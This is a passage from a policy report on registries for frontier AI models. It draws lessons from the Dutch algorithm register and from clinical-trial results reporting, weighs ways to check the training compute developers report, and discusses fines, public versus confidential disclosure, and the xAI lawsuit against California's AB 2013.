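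Existing entries are often incomplete. The Dutch data protection authority found that only 5% of registered algorithms had a fundamental-rights assessment, according to Privacy-Web's *Algoritmeregistratie in Nederland moet beter*. In one Algorithm Register entry, for a parking-related system used by Amsterdam, the impact-assessment field is blank. In a student thesis on the register's early data, Janssen found many missing or difficult values and suggested replacing some free-text fields with fixed choices.

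The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has concluded that voluntary registration has gone as far as it can. In its *Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands July 2023* (2023), it saw scope for a compulsory, risk-based duty, and it called for a registration duty again when the register reached about 1,000 entries. At that time more than half of municipalities had registered nothing. By June 2026 the share had fallen to about 43%, so progress has been slow. Some ministries have set their own deadlines. The economic affairs ministry (Ministerie van EZ) wanted its organisations to publish every high-risk system by the end of 2025.

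It is harder to tell whether anyone reads the register, because the dashboard counts organisations and descriptions but not visitors, questions from the public or decisions that changed because of an entry. A government could start by collecting those figures to find out whether its register is useful.

### How many clinical trials report on time

The sponsor of a clinical trial, usually a drug company, university or hospital, is responsible for running it. The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 requires sponsors of many trials to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry. Results are due within a year of the primary completion date, when researchers take the last measurement of the trial's main outcome. The requirement mostly covers trials of FDA-regulated drugs and devices, apart from the earliest safety trials.

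For ten years, people disagreed about which trials the Act covered. A federal rule that took effect in 2017 settled the criteria and tied them to fields in the registry. The first results under the new rule were due in January 2018, and the FDA could fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day for each late trial.

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, measured whether trials followed the rule. They downloaded the whole registry at least 15 times a month from March 2018 to September 2019. The last download had 316,342 trials. Their program applied the rule's criteria to each entry and removed 294,817 trials that the law did not cover. They then dropped 16,650 trials whose results were not yet due and 666 that had official permission to report late. They left out any trial whose entry was too incomplete to show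 whether results were due. That left 4,209 trials.

| Position on 16 September 2019 | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Results within the one-year deadline | 1,722 | 40.9% |
| Results after the deadline | 964 | 22.9% |
| No results | 1,523 | 36.2% |

Compliance stopped improving in July 2018. The median sponsor took 424 days to report results, 59 more than the law allows. The study covers only whether results were on the registry, not whether they were accurate or whether the sponsor had also published them in a journal.

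After adjusting for other features of the trials, DeVito and colleagues found that the odds of reporting on time were about twelve times as high for the quarter of sponsors with the most registered trials as for the quarter with the fewest. Companies had about three times the odds of universities, hospitals and other non-government sponsors. The US government did worst, reporting 31.4% of its own trials on time. Companies rushed to file as the deadline approached, but company trials that missed it were more likely than other late trials to stay unreported.

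### Eight notices and no fines

DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have raised more than $4 billion in fines by September 2019. They found no record of the FDA taking any enforcement action. An FDA analyst told them in 2018 that the agency preferred voluntary compliance and would concentrate on the riskiest trials.

The FDA has done a little more since then. It can send a warning called a pre-notice, then issue a formal notice of noncompliance, and then impose a fine. Wicks and Clissold (2026) counted 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021 in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. In response to a petition from the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, the agency put its pre-notices on a public dashboard but refused to start imposing fines (Citeline, *Clinical Trial Reporting*). The Good Men Project's *In a Long-Awaited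 Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency* reported that the agency had never fined a sponsor. In October 2026, the FDA sent letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs*).

On 30 March 2026 the FDA emailed more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials that seemed to lack results. It announced that April that its internal analysis had found no results for 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law. TranspariMED, a campaign group that had suggested such an approach, wrote in *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* that it expected the emails to bring out hundreds of missing results. Christopher Morten of New York University, who led the petition, feared that they would be more symbolic than substantive. Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania wanted the FDA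 to impose fines.

TranspariMED compares the FDA's figure for trials without results, 29.6%, with the 21.5% on a widely used independent tracker. It blames the gap on a badly written law, under which officials may have to read a trial's files to decide whether the duty to report results applies. If the tracker is the one that DeVito and colleagues set up in 2018, as seems likely, its figure fell from 36.2% in 2019 to 21.5%. That would be a real improvement without any fines. Nobody has shown what caused it, but public naming, the notices and sponsors' growing familiarity with the rule could each have contributed.

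The right remedy depends on why sponsors fail to report, because a reminder can fix an oversight but does much less about a company that has decided to hide its results. FDA Commissioner Marty Makary accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Wicks and Clissold, who are lawyers in this field, say the usual causes are missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over who is responsible. Two lawyers at Hogan Lovells likewise told Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*, that manufacturers and researchers may not know about the duty. Lawyers who advise sponsors have an interest in the innocent explanation, but the poor record of small sponsors and government bodies supports it.

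### What the database revealed

Before the 2007 Act, a company could run several trials of a drug and publish only those that went well. Zou, Becker and colleagues (2018) looked for this selective publication in trials supporting approvals of psychiatric and neurological drugs. Their paper, *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval*, compared 101 trials from before the Act applied with 41 from after.

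| | Before the Act | After the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trials on the registry | 64% | 100% |
| Trials with results on the registry | 10% | 100% |
| Trials without a positive result | 29 | 6 |
| of these, unpublished | 10 | 0 |
| of these, published with a misleading interpretation | 7 | 1 |

Before the Act, doctors reading the journals would have missed or misunderstood 17 of the 29 disappointing trials. The later group had only six disappointing trials, too few to prove that the Act ended the problem, and medical journals were changing their practices over the same period.

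The registry also lets researchers check journal articles against a second record. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) compared the two records for large late-stage trials published in leading journals between January 2016 and June 2017. At least one result differed in 74% of cases. Nobody could have noticed these differences without the registry, though some may be trivial and researchers cannot tell from the comparison alone which version is right.

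A compulsory registry can still lack the most useful data. *Reporting of statistically significant results at ClinicalTrials.gov* found that only half of the completed trials with posted results gave an estimate of the treatment's effect, or a test of its statistical significance, for the first main outcome. Nearly half of the studies with posted results did not seem to be legally required to post them, so much of the disclosure appears to have been voluntary.

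### Lessons for a field with a few dozen registrants

Outsiders can use the trial registry's entries to work out who owes a report, which is its most useful feature for an AI regulator. Sponsors are legally responsible for the accuracy of their entries, so if a wrong date makes a trial look overdue, the sponsor is in breach until it corrects the date. This allowed three researchers to check 316,342 trials with a program. New York's register will list companies but no models, so outsiders could not run a similar check. They could start one with only a list of models, their release dates, and whether each crossed the threshold.

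A large fine has little effect if officials never impose it. New York's daily penalty for failing to register is a tenth of the FDA's basic maximum, and its effect will depend on whether the state collects it. Making the filing a condition of something the company wants looks more promising. Results were reported for all 41 later trials in Zou and colleagues' study, 78% of them within 30 days of the drug's approval, while only about two fifths of the trials in the broader study had results reported on time. The two groups differ in other ways, since sponsors seeking approval already have the FDA's close attention. China's experience also fits this pattern, because companies that want to sell a chatbot there have a strong commercial reason to file. The customer check in the 2024 registry design relies on a similar incentive.

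A frontier-model registry should receive most of its entries on time, despite the FDA's low compliance rate, provided that its rules are clear about which models count. The FDA chose mass emails because reviewing thousands of trials case by case takes too many staff, but an AI regulator with ten or twenty companies on its list could telephone each of them. The largest AI developers also resemble the experienced trial sponsors, who mostly report, more than the small hospitals that forget.

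A high compliance rate would be less reassuring for a model registry, however. Doctors still have most of the evidence on most treatments when one trial in thirty is missing, but a single missing model could be the most capable in the world, and its developer is unlikely to have forgotten to register it. There is some sign of this problem in the trial data, where companies that missed the deadline were the least likely to report later. An AI regulator should therefore care more about finding individual gaps than about the overall compliance rate, even though the overall rate served the FDA's critics well.

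Researchers will probably also learn less from a model registry than from a trial registry. Studies of trial reporting drew on hundreds or thousands of trials, each with a main outcome that its sponsor had to name. A few dozen AI models, each with tests that its developer picked, would not support the same statistics, and a researcher could easily identify the company behind an "anonymous" figure. Regulators could narrow the gap by asking every developer to run the same small set of tests. Researchers could spot missing trial results only because sponsors had registered the trials separately from reporting the results. This is another reason to require a notice at the start of training, which would leave a record of models that a developer later decided not to mention.

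## Checking that reported compute is true

A false compute figure looks just like a true one, so it is harder to spot than trial results missing from a public database. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to confirm a developer's reported total or discover an unreported training run. The most useful check depends on how the report went wrong.

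| What went wrong | Example | Check most likely to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The developer assumes 30% utilisation when the chips achieved 60% | Comparing size, data, chips and time |
| Narrow reading of the rules | The developer leaves out private synthetic data | An audit or information request |
| Split training | The developer uses three cloud companies and reports one contract | Customer records that cloud companies share |
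| Invented figures | The developer understates tokens and utilisation so that they still agree | A cloud bill |
| Silence | The developer never mentions an internal model | A whistleblower, or chips with no declared use |

### The developer's own figures

If a developer reports a model's size, amount of training data, chips and training time, officials can already check the four against one another to catch honest mistakes. Size is the hardest to fake, because an inspector with the model's files can count the parameters. The files don't show how many tokens the developer trained on.

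Comparing the four figures doesn't reveal anything the developer left out of all of them. For example, if a company reports its pre-training accurately but omits its reinforcement learning, the figures will agree even though the total is too low.

### Customer identification by cloud companies

Developers who rent chips leave a record with another company. Cloud providers log the chip type, chip-hours, the network between the chips and power draw for billing and fraud detection. Ansari rates these records as usable now.

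A record is less useful if nobody has checked who holds the account. Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that companies renting out large amounts of AI computing power should identify their customers as banks do, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. The provider would collect tax or government identification numbers, ask what the customer wanted the chips for, and look into anyone to whom the customer sublet them. It would watch for use that did not fit the stated purpose, such as training by a customer who had planned only to run finished models. It would keep records of large requests, including those it refused, and share information with other providers to stop customers evading the checks.

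Egan and Heim would have providers add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of the legal threshold. If the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, reaching it takes about 7 million H100 chip-hours, so a customer using 10,000 H100s would trigger a warning set at half the threshold after about 15 days.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a customer-identification rule, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024). American cloud providers and their foreign resellers would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment and internet addresses, identify anyone who owned at least 25% of the customer, and keep these records for two years after the account closed. Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) describes a second duty, to report transactions with foreign persons that could result in the training of certain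 large AI models.

The proposal would have been little use for checking American developers' reports, because it exempted customers whose owners were all American. A provider would have reported a foreign start-up's large training run but not OpenAI's. The Bureau of Industry and Security described the rule's purpose as stopping foreign attackers from using American cloud infrastructure, which explains the exemption. AGORA still listed the rule as unfinished in March 2025. The rule's AI reporting duty rested on President Biden's 2023 order, which is no longer in force. Its identification duty rests on an order from January 2021, and a March 2026 notice in the Federal Register continues the national emergency behind that order. The department could probably revive the identification duty without Congress.

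The bureau has since turned to export controls. A rule in force since 19 November 2026, described in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), requires companies to have a licence to supply advanced American chips to certain data centres anywhere in the world. It covers data centres that provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in teraFLOP per second multiplied by the bit length of the number format, so the limit is about 760 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would need more than a year to perform 10^25 FLOP.

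Exporters must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers and treat the data centre's refusal to provide them as a warning sign. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sites that share work over a network count together, which makes it harder to stay below the limit by spreading work across sites. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule reverses the bureau's earlier advice that renting out computing power was outside export controls.

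The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department clearer power over rented computing. The House passed it in January 2026, but the Senate had not by mid-November, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*. A second bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Neither the bills nor the November rule would give regulators a way to see how much compute an American developer had rented.

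Customer identification rules also have limits that better drafting would not remove. Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, so no outside company bills them for the compute. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so the cloud provider that keeps the records may also gain from its customer's success.

Developers can also split a run to hide its size. Ansari cites a calculation by the research organisation RAND that the 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP used to train BLOOM, an open model from 2022, could in theory be hidden as 58 separate jobs of 10^22. Newer methods need much less communication between chips, and start-ups have used them to train models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents, though leading models are far larger. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues (2024) want providers to link accounts firmly to real companies so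 that they can spot split runs. They expect this to be manageable because few customers, mostly large corporations, buy enough compute to matter.

### A bill for 10,000 chips

Suppose a developer reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly below the EU's 10^25 threshold, and an official obtains a cloud bill for 10,000 H100 chips over 60 days. If the chips had run at their 16-bit peak the whole time, they would have performed

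10,000 × (60 × 86,400) × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP

At the usual utilisation of 20% to 60%, the total is between 1.0 × 10^25 and 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer used all the chips throughout for training that counts towards the threshold, it crossed the threshold even at 20%. The reported figure would require utilisation of only 16%, which needs an explanation.

The official has to know the type of chip as well as how many chips were used. Nvidia's older A100 has a peak of 312 teraFLOP per second. With A100s, the same bill would allow 3.2 × 10^24 to 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and the developer's report would be plausible.

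Even the H100 bill doesn't prove that the report is false, because the developer may have used the chips for other things. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) gives the example of a run declared at 10^25 FLOP that actually takes 1.5 × 10^25 because the chips repeat calculations to save memory. The EU does not count those repeats. The table shows one way the developer could have used the chips for the 60 days and still reported truthfully, assuming they ran at 40% of their peak speed throughout.

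| Use of the chips | Days | FLOP | Counts towards the EU total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model | 23 | 8.0 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | 12 | 4.0 × 10^24 | No |
| Failed runs and experiments | 10 | 3.5 × 10^24 | No |
| Answering customers with an older model | 15 | 5.0 × 10^24 | No |
| Total | 60 | 2.05 × 10^25 | |

A developer that trained one model for all 60 days and lied about it would receive exactly the same bill.

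The provider may be able to help, because training produces different patterns of power use and network traffic from other work. Ansari reports that software trained to recognise these patterns identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, and rates the method as usable now with cooperative customers. But if few customers train big models, most of those flagged could be false alarms. For example, if ten of a provider's 1,000 large customers were training big models, and the software missed 5% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, it would flag nine or ten of the ten along with about 50 others.

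The bill does put an upper limit on the compute. Even if the developer had used 8-bit arithmetic at 60% utilisation, these chips could have performed only 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so no run on them crossed the American threshold of 10^26. A company could use its bills this way to show that a state law does not cover it, as long as officials were sure they had seen every bill.

### Chips, electricity and satellite images

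If a developer owns its data centres, officials can start from the number of chips it has bought. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which inspectors add up the declared and verified uses of a company's chips and compare the total with the chips' capacity. If too little capacity is left for another large run, the company cannot be hiding one. They rate the method's feasibility as medium and estimate it could be ready in less than a year.

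Compute accounting requires a reliable list of who owns which chips. Ansari thinks a chip registry needs engineering work but no new science, partly because fewer than two dozen plants made advanced chips in 2023. Congress may soon require some tracking. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that leaders of both chambers have agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the act, wants officials to be able to tell which country each exported chip goes to. That information would not help them check the compute reported by developers who train in the United States.

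Electricity meters are usable now, but only as a rough guide. At their rated power, 10,000 H100s use about 168 megawatt-hours a day before cooling, which is hard to hide. BLOOM's training used about 3.6 megawatt-hours a day. Power use cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise false alarms. Infrared satellite images can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat, but they can't show that a known site trained two models when its owner reported one.

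### Estimates by outsiders

Epoch AI and other researchers estimate training compute with the same two formulas that developers use, taking the inputs from company papers, executives' remarks and reports about data centres. If a company publishes as much as Meta did for Llama 3.1, the estimate can be accurate to within a few per cent. Most leading developers publish almost nothing, so researchers have to infer compute from clues such as a model's benchmark scores.

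Errors in the inputs to a compute estimate multiply. If the estimated chip count could be 1.5 times too high or too low and utilisation could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, the highest possible total is nearly seven times the lowest. Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026, a rare chance to test such estimates, suggested that Vladimir Nesov's estimate for several Claude Opus 4 models had been at least three times too high. An error that large can put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold.

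Regulators can now use outside estimates to justify asking questions, but the estimates are too imprecise to justify a fine. They are most useful when a developer has filed nothing. If researchers estimate that its model used ten times the threshold amount of compute, an official has good grounds to write to the company.

### Audits, information requests and whistleblowers

A narrow reading of the rules is hard to detect from outside, because the developer's figures may be accurate for everything it chose to count. Officials have to ask what the developer left out. The European Commission can already do this through information requests, and developers near the EU threshold should have a record of their method and assumptions ready to send.

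An auditor can go further by comparing the developer's calculation with its invoices and with the log from the software that assigns jobs to chips. The log should list every job, so the auditor can add up their compute and ask why the developer's total excludes some of them. A company could edit its own log, but the edited version would not match the cloud provider's bill. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and its law could easily have required this comparison.

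Other registries already rely on inspections. McKernon and colleagues cite the US Federal Select Agent Program, which registers organisations that handle dangerous pathogens and toxins, inspects them to confirm what they have disclosed, and runs background checks on key people. Ansari rates data centre visits as usable now. An inspector can count chips but can't tell by looking at them how they were used in the past. Ansari also cites a four-level scheme for AI audits by Brundage and colleagues, who accept that the highest level, which involves short-notice inspections and constant monitoring for deception, is not yet practical.

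A whistleblower may be the only source who can expose a consistent set of false figures or a model that the company never reported. Large training runs have several potential whistleblowers, because the engineers who plan them, the staff who reserve the chips and the accountants who pay for them all know roughly how much compute they used. But regulators can't count on a tip-off, so they still need routine checks.

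### Records made by the chips

The H100 already has counters that track its operations, memory use and power. Companies could report these readings today, but Ansari considers them weak evidence against a developer that wants to cheat, because Nvidia designed the counters to find faults and software can access them. Tamper-resistant counters are still being researched. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to get them into enough data centres.

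*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie et al., 2025) proposes chips that produce a "receipt" for each piece of work. A separate processor in a tamper-proof case would monitor the AI chip and record what it did. By combining the receipts from all its chips, a developer could show that it had not trained a model above a threshold. A cloud bill can show this only if the customer rented too few chips to reach the threshold.

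Another research proposal, proof of training, has the developer save copies of the model at intervals, along with a record of the training data. An inspector then repeats a few stretches of the training and checks that the results match the saved copies. If the run were divided into 1,000 equal stretches and the inspector repeated five, the check would use 0.5% of the original compute. It would show that the reported run took place but would not rule out a second, unreported run.

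Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method that needs no change to the chip. He clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of work with a small language model. He fitted a monitor only to the permitted activities, answering requests and sitting idle, so that it would flag anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When he hid 188 bursts of training among ordinary requests, the monitor caught all of them, typically within three seconds.

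This could settle the dispute over the 10,000-chip bill by showing how many of the chip-hours were used for training. Earlier detectors learned from examples of training and were easier to fool. Kimpson reports that the detection rates of two of them fell below 50% for some disguises missing from those examples.

His own method depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. When he added 18 periods of training to the 340 periods of permitted work used to set the alarm level, the monitor missed every period of one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, though an inspector could ignore any that did not occur on many chips at once. The method is promising, but nobody has shown that it works on a large cluster.

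### Fines and the gain from hiding a model

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it is larger than the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose a company has annual revenue of 2 billion and would save 5 million by keeping a model out of the registry and avoiding the safety duties that come with registration. The table gives the maximum penalties, treating a euro as equal to a dollar.

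| Penalty | Maximum | Chance of paying needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| New York, failure to register for a year | 365,000 | No chance is high enough |
| California, one violation | 1 million | No chance is high enough |
| New York, six violations | 16 million | 31% |
| EU, 3% of worldwide turnover | 60 million | 8% |

The state penalties would still deter a company that only wants to skip the paperwork, because filing costs very little. They are a much weaker deterrent to a company that wants to avoid safety work, which would save it far more. The EU's fine is large enough to deter even a small developer, because the maximum is at least €15 million, roughly the cost of renting chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP.

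Even the EU's fine of 60 million would be too small to deter concealment if reporting a model delayed its sale, because this company earns about 167 million a month. The EU does not make developers wait for approval after they report a model, so they gain fairly little by hiding one. If a registry became a licensing system, hiding a model would be more profitable, and regulators would need larger fines or better checks.

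The chance of paying the fine is the weaker part of the calculation, because officials must find the false report, prove it and then choose to impose the fine, a step the FDA has not taken for late clinical trial results. For an internal model trained in a company's own data centre, the chance of discovery may be well below 8%. Rewards for whistleblowers could raise it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to large penalties. If the EU offered the same share, an engineer who exposed the company in this example could receive at least 6 million.

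## Making the disclosures public and usable

Publishing a compute figure lets cloud engineers, rival developers and academics, not just the agency's staff, notice if it looks wrong. But it also reveals the figure to competitors.

### Who would use a public entry

A city council choosing between two chatbots can easily compare their prices but not how their developers made them. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark that rates language models for German public bodies, scores each model's documentation against the EU's Code of Practice. The paper argues that poor documentation leaves the buyer, rather than the provider, to assess the risks.

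Researchers need to know what data a model was trained on to interpret its test results, because a model trained on a benchmark's questions will score misleadingly high on it. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) describes a court brief that warns of this problem and adds that undisclosed data can conceal personal information and illegal material. People who sue over a harm need to know which model caused it and who developed that model.

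Public disclosures would also help legislators. Until Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026, people debating compute thresholds had to rely on outside estimates, which were too high for at least one leading developer.

McKernon and colleagues nevertheless want to keep almost the whole registry confidential at first and let the public see only whether a model is registered. They worry about trade secrets, about attackers who could use test results to get round a model's safeguards, and about saboteurs who could target data centres or the people with access to a model. They also expect a confidential registry to be quicker to set up, since companies would resist it less and it would raise fewer legal questions. They compare the registry to the International Atomic Energy Agency's database of nuclear material, which only authorised staff and member states can see.

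The comparison with nuclear material fits some registry fields much better than others. A description of a developer's security could help a thief, just as the location of nuclear material could. A parameter count is far less dangerous, and the 2024 proposal puts it in the same confidential file mainly for commercial reasons.

The last risk it discusses is that disclosure could encourage racing. A company that learns of a rival's larger training run might cut short its own safety tests to keep up. But secrecy can also encourage racing, because a company that overestimates a rival's compute may rush to match a model that does not exist. Developers who want to agree on limits need to know one another's figures. OpenAI and Anthropic published measurements of their own models when they debated such limits in late 2026.

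### What a rival would learn from size, compute and time

A rival could use the number of active parameters to estimate roughly what each answer costs to produce. A dense model with 200 billion parameters, for example, needs about 4 × 10^16 FLOP to write 100,000 tokens. The rival could then estimate the developer's profit margin and how far the developer could cut its prices. The total number of parameters would also let the rival estimate how much memory the model needs. Neither figure shows how to train a model that good. Knowing the model's size would help a thief plan how much data to copy, but an attacker who had reached the files could see how large they were anyway.

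Training compute shows how efficient a developer is. If two models do equally well on benchmarks but one took a third as much compute, the less efficient developer learns that a better method exists, though not what it is, and might move researchers onto the problem. It also learns roughly what its rival spent.

Training time is most sensitive before release, when a rival that knew a run's start date and planned length could predict the launch and time its own. After release, it is sensitive mainly in combination with compute, because a rival could use the two figures to work out the size of the cluster. For example, a run of 10^26 FLOP that took 60 days needed about 49,000 Nvidia H100 chips at 40% utilisation.

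Size and compute also give away the amount of training data. For a dense model, the Commission's parameter formula rearranges to

D ≈ C / (6 × P)

so a model with 200 billion parameters and 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training must have processed about 20 trillion tokens. A registry that printed exact compute and size but kept the token count confidential would not be protecting it.

### What developers publish now

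Stanford researchers and their colleagues have measured voluntary disclosure since 2023. For the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them on 100 indicators, giving credit where a company disclosed enough information. Thirty-four indicators cover the data, compute and other resources behind a model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI.

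| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

Companies were most secretive about training data and training compute. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to seek a high one.

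The fall since 2024 is partly due to changes in the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* raised the standard for several indicators and added companies that scored badly. But some companies also became more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train its model, but gave no figure in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37.

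The index's 2024 results are encouraging for registries. That year the researchers asked companies to fill in a standard report, and the companies published new information on an average of about 17 indicators each. But companies could stop answering, and by 2025 some had. A company that publishes a model's parameters also doesn't necessarily disclose how it trained the model. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all let people download the models that the index scored, yet they averaged only 30. A high score shows that a company disclosed a figure, not that the figure was right.

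### Designs between open and closed

The usual compromise is for a legislature to make part of each entry public and keep the rest confidential. The public part could include the developer's name, the model's version and release date, whether anyone can download it, and which legal thresholds it exceeds. Customers already know most of this, so publishing it harms the developer very little.

Ranges let the public see roughly how large a model is. If the public page gave size as 100 to 500 billion parameters, compute as 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and training time as one to three months, a rival could estimate only that training used 3 trillion to 170 trillion tokens and about 3,000 to 100,000 chips. If the boundaries between the compute ranges match the legal thresholds, readers can still see which duties apply, but outsiders can no longer check the developer's arithmetic.

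With delayed release, the agency would publish the exact figures after a fixed period, such as two years. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, a rival could match the model after two years with an eighth of the compute, so the old figure would have lost most of its commercial value. Eventual publication also discourages false reports, because a developer's former staff and competitors will see what it filed.

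The agency could also give approved researchers access to the confidential file. They would sign a confidentiality agreement, work on the agency's computers and publish only results that the agency had checked for leaks. The EU's Digital Services Act already gives approved researchers similar access to data from very large online platforms. For model registries, the main difficulty would be finding people who know enough to use the files but have no ties to a developer.

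Aggregate statistics protect companies well only when they cover many companies. If an agency reported that three companies had used 9 × 10^26 FLOP between them in a year, a company that had used 4 × 10^26 would know that the other two had used 5 × 10^26. An agency could more safely publish the number of new models in each compute band or the share that had an outside safety test, neither of which would reveal much about any one company.

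### The trade-secret case against California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, is the main American test of how much AI developers must tell the public. Unlike SB 53, it covers training data rather than safety. Developers of generative AI must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that addresses 12 topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, the number of data points, and any cleaning or processing. The topics do not include compute, training time or number of parameters. The law covers releases since 2022 and has no exemption for small companies (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). Mondaq found that OpenAI and Anthropic had complied by posting summaries that named broad categories of data but no specific datasets.

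xAI sued the state in December 2025. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), it claims trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, their size, and its methods of cleaning them. Competitors who learned the sources would buy whatever they lacked, it argues. The size would show them how far behind they were, and the cleaning methods would reveal which data xAI thought most useful. Because publication destroys a secret, xAI says the law takes its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. It also argues that the law compels speech, contrary to the First Amendment, and is too vague.

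Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, doubts that a high-level summary would reveal much. A company can say it filters its data without describing the filter. Trade-secret claims are strongest for "nuts and bolts" details that a competitor could copy and weakest for general descriptions. Courts also weigh the economic damage against the law's public purpose and ask whether the company could reasonably have expected secrecy when it invested.

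In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him as saying that xAI relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that xAI had not alleged that its datasets were unique, unusually large or cleaned in a distinctive way. Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on free speech, but that was not enough to suspend the law.

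xAI appealed. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports that the appeal judges seemed sceptical of the company at a hearing on 18 November and cited recent decisions that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. Ten days later they had not yet ruled.

The compromises in the previous section would help with only some parts of this dispute. Sending the information to officials in confidence would remove most of the trade-secret complaint, because rivals would learn nothing unless the file leaked. Hattingh thinks disclosure to regulators could serve some of the public interest. Confidential reporting would probably also weaken the free-speech objection. PPC Land explains that Bernal treated AB 2013 as a duty to speak directly to the public, and such duties generally have to pass the strictest constitutional test unless the speech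 is commercial. A duty to report confidentially to an agency is different, so a compute registry should be easier to defend in court than AB 2013.

AB 2013 already lets developers give the number of data points in ranges, yet xAI still objects. Its case is weaker on size than on sources, because a wide range reveals little, while a developer cannot put the name of a dataset in a range. Delaying publication would also protect size better than sources, since a token count goes out of date, but an unusual source of good data might still be worth buying two years later.

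Courts have already tried something like access for approved researchers. Judges in copyright cases have issued protective orders that keep AI training data confidential during a lawsuit. xAI cites these orders as evidence that the data is secret, but they also show that courts can handle such data without publishing it. An illustrator could not use aggregate statistics to find out whether a developer trained on her drawings.

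In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), Monsanto objected when the US government used and disclosed data from the company's pesticide registrations. The Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets could be property, but held that the company could reasonably expect secrecy only for data it had submitted while the law promised to protect it. A registry law should therefore state from the start which fields the agency will publish and when. If the law promised permanent secrecy and a later legislature allowed disclosure, the government might have to compensate the companies.

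The appeal could also affect laws unrelated to training data. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad free-speech ruling for xAI could undermine the public reports that California, New York and Illinois require, although the lawyers and campaigners it quotes think xAI is unlikely to win. Legislators can limit the danger by putting the public and confidential reporting duties in separate sections, so a court could strike down one and leave the other in place.

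### Identifiers and formats

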